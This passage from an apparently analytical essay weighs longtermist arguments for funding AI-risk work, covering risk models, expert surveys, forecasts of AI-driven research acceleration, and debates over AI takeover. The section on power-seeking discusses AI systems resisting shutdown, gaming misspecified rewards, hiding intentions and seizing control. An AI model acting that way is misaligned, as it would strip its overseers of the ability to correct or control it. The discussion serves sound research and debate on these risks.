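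Thorstad gives more weight to an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In Aschenbrenner's model, workers produce either consumption goods, which increase existential risk, or safety, which reduces it. As people grow richer, further consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Under a range of conditions, a society that allocates its workers optimally moves them into safety fast enough to drive risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the dangers pessimists fear most, such as misaligned AI and engineered pathogens, come from technology, not consumption. Safety research can also create risks. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. There is also little reason to expect optimal allocation, because safety benefits the whole world and each country would rather let others pay for it.

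Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a misaligned superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they probably won't exist for millennia, which is too late to help if the time of perils is short.

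In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every other risk. This version of the hypothesis matters most to anyone deciding whether to fund AI preparation. A superintelligence under human control might detect engineered pathogens early, restrain rival AI systems and enforce treaties for a very long time. Most of the danger from AI might come in one transition, in which case N is 1. If the risk is 20% in that century and one in a million per century afterwards, a 1% cut in the present risk would be worth about 2,000 present centuries.

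This reply works only if AI produces safety faster than it produces new weapons, and an authority strong enough to suppress every danger could itself become an existential catastrophe. The reply also ties the belief that present risk is high to the belief that later risk will be extremely low, though a sceptic might want to keep the two separate. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology loses one of the main reasons for the first belief and the best reason for the second.

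Defenders do not need to be confident that the perils will end. If a donor gives only a 1% chance to a two-century peril followed by a risk of one in 100 million per century, a 10% cut in present risk is still worth 16,000v. Replying to this point in an online discussion, Thorstad concedes that even a one-in-a-million chance is enough on many assumptions, but he says longtermists also have to allow for other doubts. A credence of 10^-5 in the time of perils removes five zeros from the estimate, and doubts about moral theory and the possibility that the future will be bad may each remove one more. Longtermism could survive all this, but by a smaller margin.

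He also points out that risk may fall and then rise again. This is a serious difficulty, because a 20% danger once every thousand years averages about 2% per century, which limits the value of the safe future to less than fifty centuries' worth. He further claims that such a specific hypothesis should start with a very low probability, perhaps less than one in a billion, until someone gives an argument for it. That seems too harsh. Humans have survived for some 300,000 years, so extinction risk was presumably very low for most of that time. A sudden jump to 20% that then lasts forever would also be a strange pattern.

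### Three mistakes in published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to well-known calculations. He argues that they rest on a confusion between cumulative risk and risk in a single period, and that they leave out background risk and how populations actually change.

Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives illustrates the confusion about cumulative risk. He concluded from it that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. This holds only if the reduction applies to the risk over the whole billion years he considered. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, risk must average no more than about 1.8 in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times less than 20%. No single generation can bring this about, because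 if the present one runs a 10% risk, the next 100,000 would have to run none at all to bring the average down to one in a million. Bostrom's figure could still be right if there is a time of perils, but that assumption needs its own defence.

To illustrate background risk, Thorstad recalculates an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They estimated the cost of saving a year of life by spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for the next million years. But people saved from a pandemic may still die out from something else. The table shows how two of the estimates change when total extinction risk is 20% per century. Thorstad assumes that the best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100.

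| Biological extinction risk per century | Original cost per year of life | With 20% total risk, biological risk cut in every century | With 20% total risk, biological risk cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.125 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.005% | $50 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

If total risk is 1%, the last figure in the bottom row falls from $100,000 to $5,000. Similarly, preventing an AI takeover is worth less if engineered pandemics or nuclear war are likely to end civilisation soon afterwards, and worth more if it also reduces those dangers.

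Most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then shrink, whereas longtermists often estimate how many people a region could support and assume that it will be full. Thorstad cites projections by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even with no extinction risk. If the future population is that small, raising the birth rate could matter more than preventing extinction.

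Groups with high birth rates might eventually reverse the decline, or technology might make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly even in those groups, and that washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop the decline. These are reasonable doubts about the next century or two, but a projection over thousands of years assumes that social habits will hardly change. Advanced AI weakens the projection further. Thorstad notes that digital minds designed to value expansion would be much more likely than humans to fill the space available to them. He adds that longtermists might then have to favour digital populations even at the expense of human ones.

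Population growth matters even in a very optimistic scenario. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity starts settling the stars in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on giving people today a total of 10,000 years of healthy life. Preventing extinction is worth more if later extinction risk is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad adds a delay of a thousand years at each star, to give settlers time to fill one planet before they have a reason to leave for the next, and this lowers the threshold to about 0.145% per century.

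### How much depends on the assumptions

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán extends this family of models so that users can combine different paths of risk and value. The extended model measures time in years instead of centuries, and an action's effect can last for any number of years. In one example, the annual risk is 0.2229% for a hundred years, which adds up to about 20%, and then 0.01% a year until the universe ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth about 28.6 years of the world as it is now.

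The table gives results, in years of present value, for a much smaller action, which lowers risk by 0.01% of its level for five years. Under logistic growth, value rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling.

| Path of risk | Constant value | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Declining exponentially | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |
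| Time of perils | 0.009 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two perilous periods | 0.007 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |

The largest figure is about a hundred million times the smallest, although the action is the same. Under the time of perils, the action is about six million times as valuable if value grows cubically as it is if value stays constant. A second perilous period lowers the value of the action by only about a fifth, so the argument would still hold with a few future dangers if long periods of safety follow them.

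In the logistic column, rapid early growth makes the action about 360,000 times as valuable as it is with no growth, even with constant risk. This qualifies Thorstad's conclusion, because it shows that the action could be very valuable under high risk even without a time of perils, if value rises steeply before extinction has had much time to occur. An intelligence explosion might make such growth possible. However, the size of the result depends on the ceiling on value, and nobody knows how high that would be.

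The value of lowering risk also depends on how long the effect lasts. Making it last fifty years instead of five multiplies its value by about ten. Beyond that, the gains can slow down. If risk and value stay constant, extending the effect from 500 years to 2,000 adds only about 50% to its value. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions lower risk for more than fifty years, because politics and technology change and someone else might have taken the same step later anyway. For effects lasting from one to fifty years, the estimates range from 0.0001 to about 550,000 years of present value.

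All of these estimates are finite, but only because risk in the models never falls to zero and value never grows exponentially without limit. They also leave out actions that improve the future without making it more likely, which affect flourishing (F) rather than surviving (S). Muñoz Morán warns that there is very little data to fit such a model to and advises against confidence in any single estimate, a caution that applies equally to low and high estimates.

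### How high experts put the risk

In these models, r is the chance of extinction from all causes in every century. Published estimates seldom measure this. Most cover AI alone, many count permanent disempowerment together with extinction, and some have no end date. An estimate that the arrival of advanced AI carries a 10% risk is no evidence that the risk will also be 10% in the twenty-fifth century.

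A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports that other wordings also produced medians of 5%, except for one that produced 10%. People who chose to attend a Harvard talk on the subject were more worried, with a mean of 50.5% before it began.

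Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers named their concerns in their own words, and only 3% were most worried about existential risk. A researcher who was more worried about something else could still put that risk at 5%.

Some prominent people in the field give higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The same article gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, though that need not mean extinction.

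In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They thought 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if business continued as usual. But a catastrophe there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction, so these figures cannot be used as r.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation should not count as ending the future in the way extinction does, because it would probably leave survivors. Excluding such catastrophes would lower r in the models and raise the value of reducing it. The argument helps less with AI, since the critique treats superintelligence as a possible exception.

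*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the researchers' question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' agreement is weak evidence, because they learned from much of the same human writing.

Forecasters disagree far more. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three quarters of a group that included many junior AI professionals put the chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction above 10%. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters" with strong records on short-term questions. The middle 90% of their nonzero estimates of AI extinction risk by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%.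 Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their records so far give little reason to trust one group over the other about the rest of the century.

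## Judging whether AI will bring decisive changes soon

Estimates of the extinction risk from AI depend on how powerful AI becomes and how quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast that AI capable of replacing human researchers will bring a century's progress within a decade. Their argument does not depend on AI improving itself, and they think it would hold even if companies could no longer enlarge their training runs.

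To show what this pace would mean, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Since human thought would not speed up along with technology, they also imagine the century at its actual pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

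### A century in a decade

The world's supply of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. AI research effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse measure by the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution, grows much faster. They multiply two trends:

- **Cheaper models.** Each year, developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power in their largest training runs, and better algorithms get the same result from about a third of the computing. If developers used these gains only to save money, the cost of running a model of fixed ability would fall about tenfold a year.
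- **More chips.** The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year.

Together these would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, even if each one got no smarter. Starting from the equivalent of 100,000 experts, AI would match the world's ten million human researchers in about 17 months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this growth as 600 times faster than that of human research, because 2,400% a year is 600 times 4%. Measured by how often each doubles, it is only about 80 times faster. Their conclusion, though, depends on whether the total increase over a decade is large enough.

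To find out how large it must be, they use a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. Setting λ at 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and setting β at 2.4 allows for ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances. When S grows 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort must immediately jump 21.5-fold and then grow 40% a year, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, so the total increase is about 620-fold.

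Research also needs laboratories, equipment and physical work. If these account for 30% of the input to research and do not grow, the same model requires about a 7,400-fold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a 10,000-fold increase.

They then estimate how much AI research effort would grow in the decade after it matches human effort. In their aggressive scenario, AI improves the software behind AI, and the improved AI then improves it further. They put the odds that this feedback loop makes progress accelerate at roughly even. Acceleration requires each doubling of research effort to at least double the software's performance. Their conservative scenario has no such loop and no growth in training runs, but the computing power for running models still doubles every year. The table gives their two scenarios and three harsher ones, calculated by changing their inputs.

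| Scenario for the decade | Yearly growth in AI research effort | Total increase |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold |
| Conservative | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Conservative, but no new chips for running models | 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Conservative, but better training methods cut running costs less | 3.2-fold | 100,000-fold |
| Conservative, with no new chips and smaller cuts in running costs | 1.6-fold | 100-fold |

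The smaller cuts come from a study cited in a footnote by MacAskill and Moorhouse. It implies that training efficiency must rise fourfold to halve a model's running costs. Their main calculation assumes that a twofold rise is enough, which fits the steep fall in prices they observed. Their claim therefore holds even if computing power stops growing, but only if algorithms keep improving without that growth and keep making models much cheaper to run. In the most pessimistic case, the calculation still gives four or five decades of progress in one decade.

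The result also depends on how well research can be divided among many workers. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model in which extra researchers soon have little to do except wait for experiments. A 10 million-fold increase in effort then raises the growth rate of technology only 13-fold, and they concede that the case for a century of technological progress in a decade "no longer seems clear". If the increase builds up steadily over the decade, the average speed-up is about sevenfold, without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

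They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could offset slower ones in particle physics, which would be held up by the need for new machines. With so much research labour available, AI systems could also get more out of old data and plan each experiment very carefully.

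### The grand challenges

New technology would also change the physical economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock at a job paying $50,000 a year, replacing about five workers. It would pay for itself in about six months, and its owner could spend the income on more robots. Once robots can build factories and other robots, a shortage of human labour no longer limits production.

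They call the most important problems and opportunities of this period grand challenges. A development qualifies if decisions about it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1% of the gap between immediate painless extinction and a civilisation of perfectly moral, cooperative people. They name these:

- AI takeover;
- highly destructive technologies;
- concentration of power;
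- lock-in of particular values;
- AI agents and digital minds, including their legal rights;
- the ownership and settlement of space;
- competition that rewards recklessness;
- damage to people's ability to reason and find the truth, or a chance to improve it;
- abundance;
- developments that nobody has yet foreseen.

AI research could lead to highly destructive technologies. It could make it cheaper and easier to engineer a pathogen that spreads fast and resists treatment, and it could make new weapons possible. Ten billion armed drones the size of large beetles, more than one for every person alive, would take up about 160,000 cubic metres, less than the volume of a large aircraft hangar. Attacking with such swarms is currently much cheaper than defending against them. A larger industrial base could also build far more nuclear weapons.

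The speed of change could also make countries more willing to use weapons. A nuclear power that expected its rival to develop an effective missile defence might strike before the defence was ready. Technology can also reduce these dangers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend equipment for detecting new pathogens, stockpiles of protective gear and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. The order in which weapons and defences arrive matters, because a defence that comes a year after the weapon may come too late.

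**Concentration of power.** Even dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials who can refuse orders or change sides. AI systems that obeyed one person could do all of these jobs and remove that check. The same systems would make coups easier, since a few insiders with hidden access to the software might take over an entire army. A company with the most advanced technology might even build its own armed force.

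Economic growth could concentrate power without violence. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which the growth rate keeps rising, so that the size of an economy at time t is e^(t²). Suppose two countries follow this same path, but one is one unit of time ahead. Its economy is about 20 times as large as the other's when the trailing country is at t = 1, and about 150 times as large when the trailing country is at t = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same.

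### What had changed by late 2026

In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would likely match human research effort within two decades and might do so within years. Part of their evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons were then doubling about every seven months, so MacAskill and Moorhouse inferred that within three to six years AI could automate many tasks that take experts up to a month.

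Progress has been faster than that. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and would have reached seven hours by November 2026 at the earlier rate. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At the current rate, the horizon would reach a working month around September 2027, two and a half years after MacAskill and Moorhouse made their estimate.

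The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

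Each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth therefore looked more impressive than it was. This matters less for recent models, whose horizons are well past 30 minutes.

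The gains are also uneven. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily train models. A full replacement for human researchers would also have to be good at choosing which research to pursue, which is much harder to check. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

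More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached these conclusions. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she judged from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires the pace to double, plausibly because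 of AI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts sharply because of the assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Less than three months earlier, the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

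They tried several ways of extrapolating:

| Method | When AI could replace the best human AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in researchers' productivity | Mid-2028 |
| The group's own model, limited to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

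The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data. The group's model had also given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November 2026, even in its most aggressive version. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the model was wrong, but the estimate could also be too high.

Their forecasts have also moved in the other direction. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario of a rapid takeoff. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Someone deciding on a ten-year grant should not rely heavily on any particular month, but every version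 of these forecasts puts the decisive period well within the two decades that MacAskill and Moorhouse allowed.

### Whether progress will run into bottlenecks

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* criticises the idea that self-improving AI will grow more capable at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than humans. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have given. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more effort than the last. Any stage of research that AI cannot speed up will eventually limit overall progress, and computing depends on physical resources that cannot grow quickly forever. Large increases in inputs also often bring much smaller gains in performance. In chess and Go, steady improvement has required exponential growth in computing power.

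MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid part of this criticism because their argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself at an accelerating rate. Their model assumes that ideas become harder to find, at a rate estimated from economic data since 1930. The argument about bottlenecks applies to them more directly, because the pace of experiments determines whether millions of extra AI researchers would have useful work to do.

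Tom Davidson of Forethought considers what METR's assessment implies for this dispute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of when AI will automate AI research from the question of whether progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. He now expects automation much sooner but has become only moderately more confident in an intelligence explosion. For an explosion to happen with a fixed supply of chips, three links have to be strong enough:

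1. More capable AI must do much more research work.
2. More research work must increase total research output, even with limited computing power for experiments.
3. More research output must produce much more capable AI.

Davidson thinks the evidence greatly strengthens the case for a link between capability and research work. As for the link between work and output, he thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse, but that a shortage of computing power could still matter later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case progress would slow if training runs stopped growing. That would also weaken the scenarios in which MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that algorithms improve while training runs stay the same size.

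If a tenth of the research process always takes as long as it does now, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast. A twofold speed-up shows only that the part AI cannot accelerate makes up no more than half of the current process. The 2026 evidence therefore weakens the objection that bottlenecks would prevent any large acceleration, but leaves open whether they would prevent a tenfold one. It also comes from AI research at one company, where experiments run on computers, so it is weaker evidence about medicine or engineering.

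Thorstad's point about inputs and performance also still holds. A model with twice the time horizon is not twice as intelligent in any obvious sense, and nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to transform science. But the argument for a century of progress in a decade doesn't require a unit of intelligence, because it depends on whether AI systems can do the work of a very large number of researchers, and evidence from research companies bears directly on that.

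### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption by people and organisations, and argue that different things limit the speed of each. Electric motors, for example, took decades to raise factory productivity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals and other organisations where mistakes can kill people have good reasons to adopt AI slowly.

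Narayanan and Kapoor also think benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is in practice, because the tests cover what is easiest to measure. They expect people to keep control of AI and many jobs to shift towards supervising it. They recommend making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, rather than taking drastic measures to prevent superintelligence.

The METR results on judgement fit this view. Kapoor told reporters that he was not surprised models fell short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed METR's attempt to measure them. The acceleration at Anthropic fits the view less well, because AI companies can adopt their own tools without waiting for customers or regulators. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does not necessarily slow AI progress. If these companies automate most of their research, AI could advance a long way before the rest of the economy has adapted to earlier models.

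The objection still applies to science and industry in general. A model that designs a thousand promising drugs in a week does not shorten the time needed to see whether patients recover. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that competition will push countries to remove obstacles, and that a few countries growing very fast would be enough to transform the world economy. Their reply seems plausible for factories and power plants, but they have little evidence yet of how quickly governments would act.

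Slow adoption also protects against some of the grand challenges better than others. Mass unemployment would require thousands of firms to change how they operate, whereas a coup with automated weapons might require only one army or company to do so. Someone who accepts most of Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy could therefore still worry about concentrated power, unless they trust the people who would be giving the orders as well as expecting humans to stay in control of AI.

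### From useful power to catastrophic power

AI takeover requires something more than fast progress. The AI systems must want, or act as if they wanted, to take control. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

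- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control in an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that the other claims follow. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he points out, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that AI will take over has to show that AI systems would care so little about such things that they would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power.

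One common argument is based on failures of training. Developers often reward a model for something slightly different from what they want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Goals learned in training can also lead to the wrong behavior in new situations. When keys were plentiful, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

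Thorstad agrees that such errors will happen and that some will escape detection, but he denies that the examples show errors on the scale a takeover requires. Many involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand a good deal about human morality. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

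This test is weak evidence about what powerful agents would do. A system can understand that an action is wrong without being motivated to avoid it, and, as Thorstad acknowledges, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have good reason to hide that. But his general point doesn't depend on the test. Those who predict a takeover still have to explain why small errors in training would grow into catastrophic ones.

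Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

(1 − γ)/γ × expected value of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward it gets immediately, and γ is how much it values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The expectation averages over what the agent might find rewarding. A state gives the agent more power if it leaves the agent better able to get whatever it turns out to want.

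Suppose an agent can either enter a room with several possible states or shut down and remain in a single state forever. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of distributing them among the states favour the room as favour shutdown, because the room leaves more options open. They suggest that AI systems would therefore tend to resist shutdown and, by extension, to accumulate resources at others' expense.

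Thorstad objects that resisting shutdown is not the same as pursuing world domination. An agent can want to keep its options open in order to help people or save whales. He also replaces the example's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. So either developers could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland, or the number of available states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would choose.

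He adds that an agent acts on its actual rewards, not on rearranged versions of them. If it values shutdown at 3 and nothing in the rooms at more than 2, it will shut down. The theorem would predict the agent's behaviour only if training were likely to produce a nearly random arrangement of rewards. Developers select goals deliberately, though imperfectly, so defenders of the argument need evidence about which goals training produces.

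The 2026 findings on the pace of AI don't refute this objection. They make it more likely that companies will soon build systems capable of taking power, but they don't show that those systems would try. Thorstad doesn't show that they wouldn't try, and he asks for an argument that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose takeover argument he criticises, claims only that some misaligned systems would seek power over humans in high-impact ways. If companies deploy millions of agents, a few dangerous ones might be enough for a takeover, unless other AI systems could contain them.

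For a donor, the objection matters most in choosing between the grand challenges. It lowers the expected value of work against AI takeover, by an amount that depends on how likely catastrophic misalignment still seems. But it doesn't weaken the case for preventing people from using obedient AI to seize power, because that danger arises even if every system does exactly what its owner wants.

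## Checking whether today's actions can have lasting effects

Fast progress in AI would not be enough to make today's work matter in a thousand years. A common objection to longtermism is that the effects of almost anything people do fade or become impossible to predict long before the far future. Thorstad develops this objection in *The scope of longtermism* by asking how often the best option has expected long-run benefits that exceed the expected short-run effects of every alternative. He thinks this is rare because most effects fade quickly, many others have possible benefits and harms that roughly cancel in expectation, and people don't notice most of the options that would be exceptions.

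### Why most long-run effects are small

Larger long-run effects are usually less likely, so their expected value depends on how fast the probability falls as the effects grow. If effects a thousand times larger are only ten times less likely, the largest effects account for most of the expected value, but if they are a million times less likely, they add almost nothing. In Thorstad's example, effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation equal to ten lives saved, so the chance of an effect worth more than fifty lives is below one in a million.

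His evidence that effects fade comes from persistence studies, a field in which researchers look for past events that still shape the present. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but half a century later economists found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Their recovery is weaker evidence than the comparison between areas, because both cities might have grown larger without the bombs.

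Researchers have found a few effects that may have lasted for centuries. The plough may have led to a sharper division of labour between men and women, and the slave trade may have left the African regions it hit hardest poorer and less trusting. The Catholic Church may have spread some of the psychological traits now typical of Western societies. Thorstad argues that such findings are rare and often disputed, and that most of these events also had very large effects at the time. The slave trade killed and enslaved millions of people, which was reason enough to oppose it regardless of its later effects.

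Effects wash out when people know too little to tell whether good or bad ones are more likely. A careless driver might hit the future founder of a world government, or might hit her chief opponent. Thorstad uses a formula from economics to show how much weight an unreliable forecast deserves. Suppose someone begins with no idea whether an action helps or harms the far future, and then sees a forecast that it will do an amount of good s. The good they should expect is

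s ÷ (1 + variance of the forecast's errors ÷ variance of the values they thought possible beforehand)

If the forecasting errors have 99 times the variance of the prior values, a forecast of 1,000 lives saved justifies expecting only 10. Thorstad thinks forecasts of the far future are at least very noisy. Forecasts only 20 to 30 years ahead have a mixed record, and few professional forecasters are willing to make predictions centuries ahead. The number of malaria deaths that bednets will prevent is also much easier to predict than their total effect on population, growth and government.

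In this formula, noise shrinks an expected benefit but does not remove it, so a benefit that is large enough before accounting for noise can still be substantial afterward. A large benefit does not help in the same way against cluelessness.

Even when an action with exceptional long-run value exists, people may not know about it. Perhaps treating seventeen particular children for blindness, each on the right day, would change history for the better. But a donor with $5,000 has no way to find those children and in practice chooses between half a dozen charities.

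### Whether a few exceptions are enough

Thorstad accepts that one programme, the Space Guard Survey, may avoid all three problems. Since the 1990s, the survey, funded by the US Congress, has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, for $70 million. It may avoid the problems because extinction is permanent, astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction, and Congress already knew of a workable plan.

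Longtermists can reply by pointing to this exception, since Thorstad acknowledges that a single option of this kind can be enough to make longtermism true of a decision. Almost anyone with $100 to give away could spend it on finding asteroids, so it doesn't matter to them that the effects of most other options fade. Whether asteroid detection is such an option depends on the size of the future, since on Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate it does less good than bednets.

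The reply supports AI preparation less strongly, because the evidence about asteroids does not apply to AI. Thorstad points out that AI risk is much harder to forecast and that even rich philanthropists may struggle to change such a large industry. Their efforts can also backfire. Effective altruists invested at least $30 million in OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful about safety, but they lost their places on its board in late 2023, and their money may turn out to have helped the company build dangerous systems. Funders of AI work therefore need separate reasons to think its effects will last and be good.

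### When later events cancel the gain

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* measures how much it matters that the effects of actions can fade. It studies attempts to put the world into a better state that then lasts. For the benefit to last, the worse state must also be one that would have lasted without the attempt. A reform that would have happened fifty years later anyway produces only fifty years of benefit, even if nobody ever reverses it. Preventing extinction can lose its effect too, either through later catastrophes, which Thorstad's models include, or because another intelligent species would have taken humanity's place.

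In Tarsney's models, such cancelling events occur at a constant rate, r per year, so the chance that an effect lasts t years is e^(−rt). At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, an effect has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a 0.005% chance of lasting 100,000 years.

If humanity never leaves the solar system, the expected value of work against extinction is roughly

p × v ÷ r

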